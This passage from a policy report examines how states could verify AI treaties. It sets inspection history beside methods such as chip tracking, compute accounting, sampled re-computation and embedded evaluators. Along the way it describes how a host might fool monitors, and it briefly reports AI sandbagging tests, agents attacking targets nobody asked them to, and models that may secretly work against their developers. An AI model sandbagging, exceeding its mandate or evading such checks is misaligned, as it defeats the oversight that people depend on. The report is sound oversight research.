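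Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. One of its two sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been built to make anthrax during the Second World War, and the inspectors found derelict equipment there that plainly dated from the 1940s. The other, in Groton, Connecticut, was a working site. Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's business. In Liverpool, the Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax. Officials from two British ministries helped the company, and it showed without much trouble that it had only packaged vaccine. Evans may have had an easier visit because it was better prepared, though it probably also had fewer secrets that a visitor could use.

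The reaction in the American drug industry lasted much longer than the visits. In talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the industry's trade association wanted every surprise inspection to require approval from three-quarters of the governing council. Kelly counts the industry's hostility among the reasons why the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. Tucker reports that the Pentagon and two other departments also wanted weaker inspections, partly to protect American military research. An AI agreement would depend on companies at least as secretive as Pfizer, and one badly received visit could turn them against the agreement for years.

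At Russian sites, the teams saw large-scale production lines in reinforced buildings, chambers for testing germ clouds, and space for filling weapons. Kelly says this confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty after 1975, though it fell short of a "smoking gun". However, the British and American teams reported only to London and Washington. There was no joint assessment with the Russians, and the reports were still secret when Kelly was writing, so other members of the convention had to rely on the two governments' accounts of what their inspectors had seen.

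Technical talks in 1994 produced rules that limited each visit to two days and required all sides to agree on its purpose. The main obstacle was access to Russia's military laboratories. Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to open them that August, but no visit had taken place by the following May, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996). Western leaders had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American Secretary of State never answered.

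### Choosing who comes through the gate

A state that must accept inspections may still be able to reject particular inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. The state can also object later to an inspector it has already accepted. The agency then has to propose a replacement. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

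A government may refuse an inspector because it suspects that person of spying or has a quarrel with their country. In late 1997 Iraq went further and expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors, and the commission withdrew nearly all the others rather than let Iraq choose its staff. Refusals do the most damage to an inspection when the host rejects people because they are skilled. These refusals are hard to distinguish from others because a host does not have to give its true reason.

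On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, whom the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described as having unique knowledge of enrichment technology. Counting an earlier withdrawal, Iran had removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported, although the inspectors worked for none of those governments.

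The four governments protested in a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2023). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reports that Grossi called the step unprecedented, but that Iran had a right to reject inspectors and the Board took no action in November. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors left the country in early July. Some returned that August, but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

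A veto over individual inspectors would be especially useful to a state that wanted to hide AI training, because few people could recognise a disguised run. Suppose nine of an inspectorate's 60 inspectors have that skill. A host that rejected three of the nine would turn away only 5% of the staff but a third of the inspectors able to recognise such a run.

Treaties can narrow the veto, as Euratom's does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object in advance to people on the OPCW's list, but it cannot remove anyone from the team once it has been told of an inspection. An AI agreement could also limit the number of refusals. Mutual inspection discourages refusals too, because a state that rejects its rival's best engineers can expect the rival to reject its own. Iran did not face this risk because it had no inspectors in France or Germany.

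### Why governments still want their own people

This history does not make national inspectors a mistake. The best argument for them is that a government tends to believe its own experts and act on what they report. UNMOVIC's experience in 2003 shows that independent findings may have little influence on a government that has already made up its mind. American specialists might have been more persuasive with the same findings, but this is hard to know because American intelligence was itself badly wrong about Iraq.

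Governments also tell their own inspectors things they would not tell an international staff. Kelly considers information from defectors crucial to the visits in Russia, because the teams could compare what their hosts said with what Pasechnik had described. One member of the Soviet team that visited America in 1991 later defected too, and confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the Western visitors. London and Washington would probably not have given such information to an organisation that also employed Russians.

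UNSCOM could begin work quickly because governments lent it specialists and paid their salaries. A government that badly wanted to know what its rival was doing could also pay AI engineers far more than the IAEA pays its inspectors.

The same loyalty makes it hard for others to rely on these inspectors. Kelly warns that political views and outside intelligence can influence a technical judgement, and he saw Western experts reach quite different conclusions about how much of Russia's programme had survived. An excluded state that saw only the American conclusions would have no way to judge which experts were right.

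### Did the safeguards against spying work?

International employment has the best record of the remedies governments have tried. UNMOVIC and the IAEA can dismiss an inspector who takes orders from home, and a government that wants to use an inspector has to recruit them as a spy rather than instruct its own employee. This arrangement doesn't keep intelligence services out altogether. UNSCOM's chairmen worked for the UN and still did not know what American agencies were doing under UNSCOM's cover. It would help if the inspectorate also controlled its own technicians and decoding, which UNSCOM did not.

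Mixed teams have worked only where their members shared an aim. British and American experts visited Russia in joint teams of up to 15 people and apparently worked well together. ABACC's cross-national inspectors also share an aim. In Korea, mixing the teams brought the dispute into the inspectorate. A mixed team of Americans and Chinese might do better if each inspector could record a dissent and neither side could stop the other from finishing its measurements.

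IAEA staff take a secrecy oath that binds them even after they leave, which probably discourages them from selling a company's secrets to a competitor. But the oath is weak protection against an inspector's own government, which is unlikely to punish an inspector for handing over secrets it asked for. Oaths can also conceal abuse. Much of what the public knows about the eavesdropping in Iraq came from Ritter and anonymous officials who chose to talk.

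Limits on equipment are easier to enforce, because a host can check a bag more easily than a person's loyalties. Rivals agreed on such limits for the Open Skies cameras. UNSCOM's inspectors carried scanners that Iraq did not know about, and American agencies later slipped in equipment without even the UN's knowledge. But in Russia, strict limits on recording and sampling left the visitors relying mainly on what they could see and what officials told them. Kelly found that such limits work only when the host cooperates a good deal in other ways, and that a host who abuses them looks more suspicious.

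## What would inspectors of AI need to see, and could they see it without learning secrets?

Negotiators need to know what inspectors must find out before they can sensibly limit what inspectors carry and record. For AI, this depends heavily on the rule being checked. Inspectors can check that a country has no more than 100,000 advanced chips by counting them, but to check that none of those chips trained a forbidden model, they need evidence about calculations that may have finished months earlier.

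In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and colleagues break the inspectors' task into four questions. Did the host produce its declared models the way it says it did? Do those models have the properties the agreement requires? Has the host accounted for all the work its known data centres did? Does it have other data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody knows about? To answer these questions, inspectors would have to look in several places, each holding different secrets.

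| What inspectors examine | Claim they could check | What they need to see | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Numbers and locations match the declaration | Racks and serial numbers, or signals from the chips | National computing capacity, military sites |
| Buildings and power | A site could not support a large training run | Halls, cables, electricity use | Weak points, how busy the developer is |
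| Computation | The chips did only the declared work | Logs, code, data, saved copies of the model | Training methods, model weights, customers' data |
| Finished models | A model passes an agreed test | Its answers to test questions | Its abilities, including military ones |
| Staff and records | There are no undeclared projects | Interviews, plans, messages | Research ideas and schedules |

### Chips and their whereabouts

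Counting chips needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, so that no chips can leave unnoticed. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says that such visits could begin almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because many small sites may soon be able to train a model together and few companies make the chips. According to the United Nations brief, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors could compare its output with the chips they find.

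Inspectors could also locate chips from a distance. Servers in known places send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Slow network equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer, provided the reply comes from that chip. The chip proves this by signing the reply with a secret key, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could send false replies from somewhere else.

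Nvidia is introducing location checks for cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has not given a start date and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate could show whether a chip is in Tennessee or Shenzhen, but not whether it is in a declared building or the one next door. They are meant to curb smuggling, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses them as a way to enforce American export controls, so China would hardly accept the same tool as neutral evidence under a treaty.

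Chips already in use are harder to trace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, an agreement under which two countries would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The rest could still be dangerous. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (an invented figure), the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. Together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days, although they would probably be scattered among many owners who could not easily combine them.

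A chip count reveals less than any other kind of inspection, but it can still expose secrets. The United Nations brief says the conflict between transparency and security is sharpest where basic facts such as location or capacity give away other strategic information. For example, a government that admits to having 20,000 chips beside an air force headquarters also tells its rival something about its air force.

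### Halls, cables and electricity

An inspector in a data centre may learn more from the cables than from the chips. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Inference (running a finished model to answer questions) sends mostly text in and out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest limiting the connections, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast links within each group but only very slow links to anything outside it.

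A slow outside link might prevent training across it while still letting a model's answers through. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the link carries 10 million bytes a second. Sending one full update of the weights would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and an ordinary training run needs a great many updates. A 1,000-word answer of about 6,000 bytes would pass through in less than a thousandth of a second. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough.

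The weakness is that researchers are learning to train models with much less communication between chips, so nobody can say how much a given limit would slow down a determined developer three years from now.

Such limits also suit only some agreements. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes between showing that chips run only permitted models and showing that training stays within agreed bounds. Evidence that chips run only inference could support a complete pause in training. If an agreement allows smaller training runs, inspectors have to check the training itself, which Lui considers technically harder. Slow cables would not help in that case because they would also obstruct the permitted runs.

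Visitors touring the halls also see how the host arranges its clusters and where an attacker could cut off the power or cooling. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This is good advice for new buildings but does little to help a government that already has chips in its intelligence headquarters.

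### Why does a computation leave so little behind?

Inspectors at Brazil's enrichment plant did not need to see the centrifuges, because the amount of uranium going in had to equal the amount coming out. Comparing inputs and outputs at a data centre would not show what its chips had calculated, because the energy it takes in as electricity all leaves as heat regardless. Anyone with access can also copy or delete the files it produces without changing any physical stock that inspectors could count. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can watch one another's investments in chips and power from outside, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing.

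Computation leaves some physical traces while it runs. A chip's electric current rises and falls in patterns that depend on its task. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 chip as it trained models, ran them and did unrelated work. Some recordings include training hidden within what was declared as ordinary service to customers, the kind of deception inspectors would have to detect. To recognise it, they would need to know what honest work looks like, and a dishonest host could mislead them from the start if it supplied the recordings they learned from.

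It is also much easier to recognise training on one chip in a laboratory than in a hall of thousands of chips whose owner is trying to mislead the inspector. Scher and Thiergart expect measurements such as power use to be hard to interpret when the host is a well-resourced state. They think a brief look at the host's code would help inspectors learn what honest work looks like, but this would also expose some of the secrets that external measurements are supposed to protect.

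One thing that a host can't create or destroy at will is time on its chips. If inspectors know how many chips a site has, they know the most work it could have done in a month. Compute accounting uses this fact:

unverified chip-days = chip-days available − chip-days verified

This is similar to the calculation ABACC does for uranium. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 270,000 of those chip-days. The chips may have been idle for the other 30,000. But at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, they could also have done about 10²⁴ operations in that time, enough for the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow anyone. A 10% gap at a moderately large site would therefore be too big.

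In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its computing, recording the chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data for each job. The public would see only totals, such as the share of computing used to make models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They admit that the basic version could not withstand companies trying to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

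That seems accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but it would not be enough to enforce a ban on single runs, because 6% of a month's work at a site with 100,000 chips is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Auditors would also have to see the underlying records that identify customers and describe training data.

### Testing a finished model

An agreement might require a developer to show, before releasing a new model, that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon. To check this, inspectors would have to question the model. Running it on their own machines would give them its weights, but if the host ran it for them, the host could secretly substitute a weaker model.

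Cryptography may let inspectors check AI developers' claims without learning their secrets. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for generating zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer commits to one model and can then prove that a particular response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would not show how the developer trained the model or whether the developer has a better, undeclared one.

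Another approach uses confidential computing, a feature that many AI chips already have. The host supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test questions, and both approve the software that runs the test. Both sides see the result, but neither sees what the other supplied. According to Scher and Thiergart and the United Nations brief, today's version probably could not keep out a capable intelligence service.

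A secure test may still measure a model's capabilities poorly. MIRI's summary says that as of 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, among the open problems. The score itself may also be secret. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, its exact score would interest a rival's armed forces, so inspectors should learn only whether it is above or below an agreed limit.

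### People and their records

Documents and conversations can reveal projects that cameras would miss, but they also reveal the most about how a developer works. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

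So even people who had seen the records were unsure what they meant, and no one else could check. A company could hardly use the same arrangement with a rival state, because it would be showing the unredacted records to the people it most wanted to keep them from.

Interviews and whistleblowers can be more selective, since a member of staff could report that a secret training run exists without saying how it works. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of such reports depends on how many people a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 64% with 50 people and about 18% with ten. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so such reports will become less dependable as evidence.

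### How soon could the tools be ready?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle show compliance without the others. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, namely network taps that copy the data passing between chips and sensors that measure things like power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. With several layers, a cheat would need to defeat all of them.

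Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They still think states could verify rules about data centres within a few years, by installing special-purpose hardware in them and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They are much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

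| | Usable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with uncertain results | Chip features and external devices, which cheats could probably get around until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, and some transfers of chips or knowledge | Rules on data-centre computation: not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
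| Scher and Thiergart | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research; one monitor that could fit existing chips might take under two years to design and test |

The three reports mostly agree, but they are not independent. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also contributed to the Oxford report. The United Nations brief drew on a wider panel, including several of the same people, and found no consensus on whether hardware-based checks between states are feasible. Its experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

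The reports differ most over what to do until the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart would use physical access until then, which makes sense for counting chips, checking cables and guarding doors. It is much less convincing for computation, which inspectors can't see even from inside the hall. Scher and Thiergart themselves rely partly on re-running work in a data centre that all sides trust, and they call that "a tall order". They also tend to understate the risk of replacing devices with people, which is that more visits give inspectors more chances to learn secrets. The governments in Coe and Vaynman's account refused inspection because of that risk.

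The tools have advanced since 2025, though mostly as prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the feasibility of many proposals, still lists cryptographic proof of training and tamper-proof monitoring processors as "requires R&D". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes two practical trials. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network traffic of a rack of H200 chips and recomputes some of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100s and asked a government-funded team to try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the failures too, so its results should be more informative than a company's own demonstration.

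Interest is also growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology in Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. If governments wanted to pause training before then, they might have to use cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims any expertise, suggests that a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed them to reopen. That seems right, since inspectors can tell that a data centre is switched off far more easily than they can tell what it is computing. But few governments would accept such expensive verification unless they were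 badly frightened.

### Re-running part of a training run

The most developed idea for checking a computation is to repeat a small part of it. If a country declared a permitted training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as large as GPT-4's, repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. It also might not show whether the declaration was true, because training starts from random numbers. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs with different random starting points but exactly the same procedure end with different, equally valid weights.

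The developer can avoid this difficulty by saving a complete copy of the model at intervals. Suppose these copies divide the run into 10,000 segments. Someone who starts from one saved copy and uses the same code, data and random choices should arrive at the next copy, apart from small rounding differences.

1. As the run proceeds, the host encrypts each saved copy, together with the code and data for the next segment. It gives the inspectors a hash of each encrypted file, the kind of mathematical fingerprint that participants in Mayhew and colleagues' workshop considered for warhead records. The host keeps the files and the key, but can no longer alter a file without changing its hash.
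2. After the run, the two sides choose 60 segments at random. Each side picks a secret number and hands over a hash of it before either number becomes known. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to select the segments, so neither side can steer the choice.
3. The host brings the encrypted files for those segments to a facility that both sides trust. The inspectors confirm that the hashes match the ones they already hold.
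4. Computers inside the facility decrypt the files, repeat each segment and compare the result with the next saved copy.
5. The inspectors see only "match" or "no match" for each segment, much as Britain and Norway's information barrier showed a green or red light. The computers then erase everything else.

Repeating 60 segments out of 10,000 takes 0.6% of the original computing, or 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A facility with 1,000 H100 chips could finish in about three and a half days. If the host had invented 5% of the record to disguise other work, the chance of catching it would be

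1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one segment were false, the chance of detecting it would be 0.6%. That may not matter much, because one segment in 10,000 covers too little computing to hide a large run.

Both sides have to take several things on trust.

| | What the host relies on | What the inspectors rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | They reveal nothing about the files | The host can't find a different file with the same hash |
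| Choice of segments | The inspectors can't aim for the most secret parts | The host can't predict which parts it must show |
| Computers | They don't keep or transmit what they process | They really repeat the work, and nobody has rigged the answer |
| Building | No visitor can reach the machines while they hold secrets | The host can't alter the machines between inspections |

If all this holds, a series of matches is strong evidence that the declared run took place and used roughly the declared amount of computing. The inspectors should always check the opening segment to confirm that the run began from random numbers and not from an earlier model that the host had already trained with a lot of undeclared computing.

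A match does not rule out another run on other chips, so inspectors still need the chip count and the accounts. They also need a separate check that the model in use is the one whose training they sampled. Repeating the calculation would not reveal whether the host used a stronger, undeclared model to write the training data. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of partial check among the unsolved research problems. A match also does not show whether the model is dangerous.

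A "no match" result may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty chip or rounding errors. The two sides would have to agree in advance how large a difference to tolerate and what to do when a comparison fails. Repeating the segment on other machines would be a sensible first step.

Slow connections out of the facility can protect model weights almost completely, but they do very little to protect the ideas behind them. Suppose a hidden fault lets 1,000 bits a second escape. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but a page of text explaining a valuable training method, at perhaps 24,000 bits, would take 24 seconds. A developer whose main advantage is its methods would therefore have good reason to worry.

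Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the trusted facility unnecessary, because the host could prove that it had done the calculation without showing anyone the files. So far, these proofs have progressed further for running models than for training them.

### Whose chips should do the checking?

The computer in the middle is the hardest part of this example to arrange. American companies design the best AI chips, and China would worry that an American chip might secretly store or transmit what it processed. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Amodo's pilot runs on Nvidia hardware, so even if it succeeds, it won't resolve these worries.

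Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 researchers discussed a design intended to work "without trusting either side's chips". Inspectors would add devices to existing data centres to record what passes through the network, and would check samples in a separate cluster with strict limits on what can leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device, a gateway that captures all traffic entering or leaving a cluster. The gateway would supply only raw evidence, so someone would still have to work out from it whether the declared computation took place and whether it was allowed.

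Inspectors could guard against a rigged answer by repeating each segment on two machines, one supplied by each side, and accepting the result only if both machines agree. An American machine programmed to report false matches would then give a different result from the Chinese one. Using two machines would make the tolerance for rounding harder to set, because different chips round differently. It would also not prevent leaks, since both machines would have access to the secret files, so walls, guards and restricted cables would still be needed.

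The two sides could also buy more equipment than they need and take some of it apart. If someone has tampered with ten of 100 supposedly identical devices, opening 20 at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, provided the examiners can recognise tampering. They probably can with a simple device. An advanced chip is harder to check because it has billions of components, and a flaw in the original design would look the same in every copy. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need a reliable way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. The first jointly trusted machines may therefore have to be simple and slow, which is tolerable if they only have to repeat 0.6% of the work.

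The building presents similar problems. The United Nations brief suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Each party would need to watch the construction as well as the finished site, because a device hidden in a wall would defeat all the later precautions.

A still more ambitious proposal would require several governments to approve each large training run cryptographically before it could start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that nobody has built a prototype or decided what should happen if one government doesn't respond. Without a rule for that case, a state could block its rival's permitted work by ignoring requests for approval.

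Joint equipment also needs engineers from both countries. China would be unwise to rely on a machine its own specialists had not helped design, even if the American designers were fully open about it. Cankaya found a young AI safety community in mainland China but almost no one there working on treaty verification. The joint American and Chinese paper by Shih, Song and colleagues suggests this is beginning to change.

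### What if a smaller run is enough?

This equipment would be of little use if the limit it enforced no longer restrained anyone. Governments like compute thresholds because computing is easier to measure than danger. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computing, so a fixed threshold becomes more permissive every year.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. An agreement that required inspection only above 10²⁶ would not have covered them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out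 that the statement covers most of the models, not all, and that Anthropic's largest may well have used more.

Better algorithms could make runs harder to detect, depending on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues' draft sets it at 10²⁴ operations, which would still catch anything close to 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. A run of 10²⁶ operations is also quite conspicuous, because it would occupy about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days and draw some 40 megawatts. But if algorithms improved enough to get the same result from 10²⁵ operations, the developer would need only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, which many ordinary factories use.

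Low limits have the same problem. The 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, they could achieve the same result in six months. Governments would then have to lower the limits on both runs and private chips, and inspectors would have many more places to visit.

A limit on single runs also doesn't cover the experiments developers run to improve their algorithms. Each may be small, but together they use a great deal of computing. Dean and Larsen's proposal handles this better because it restricts the total that a company spends on making models more capable. But it requires auditors to judge the purpose of each job, which is harder than measuring its size.

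Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers set limits partly according to pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before the developer teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects better algorithms, because they lower the loss too. Kaplan thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A developer could make a model much more capable in the later stage of training without changing its pretraining loss. Inspectors also could not measure the loss from outside the building. They would need to test the unfinished model on text that its developer had not used to train it, and would probably need the same trusted facility as before.

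The number of chips also grows while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. As each acquires more computing power, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly, leaving the other country less time to respond once it notices. In one of Gan's examples, the pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. The exact figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that inspectors should keep counting new chips even when every known training run has stopped.

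## How close is present practice to letting another country inspect AI developers?

The outsiders who know most about the leading AI developers work for private organisations rather than foreign governments, and they have access because the companies invited them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six of them company laptops and office space.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

The invitation came in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should slow down how quickly they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

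Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing, employee-level access, to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Only the third step could bring in foreign inspectors, and Amodei is least confident about that step.

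The evaluators come from METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's team has six people, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company.

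Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can redact information in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it is judging. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant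 with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right about the power to end the arrangement, which a foreign government would care about most. The charge that METR is too friendly looks weaker after its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then, a judgment that evaluators who wanted to please Anthropic could have left out.

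METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redactions were a much bigger problem in METR's October assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evaluators can publish less of what they see as they get closer to what makes a company competitive.

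Evaluators' financial independence is another difficulty. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is about $200 million a year from each company, or forty times ABACC's annual budget. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has some interest in their trusting the product. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation, or set standards for what evaluators should see and how they should report it.

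### What OpenAI allowed

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the materials OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developer, and whether any model has tried.

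Apollo's terms include a rule about interviews that treaty negotiators might find useful. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Similarly, when a state refuses to admit an observer under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors record the refusal in their report. Apollo's rule protects a host from unverified claims, but it would be dangerous in an agreement between rivals, where one engineer's account might be the only evidence of a secret training run.

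Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which evaluators would then try to confirm or refute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to confirm yet. She writes that companies don't make standard claims about risk, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. ABACC's inspectors, by contrast, have something definite to measure, which is nuclear material. A Chinese inspector with METR's access to Anthropic would face the same difficulty as METR if the agreement concerned safety, but not if it only limited the number of chips.

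### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

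The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and at first had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor its models and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

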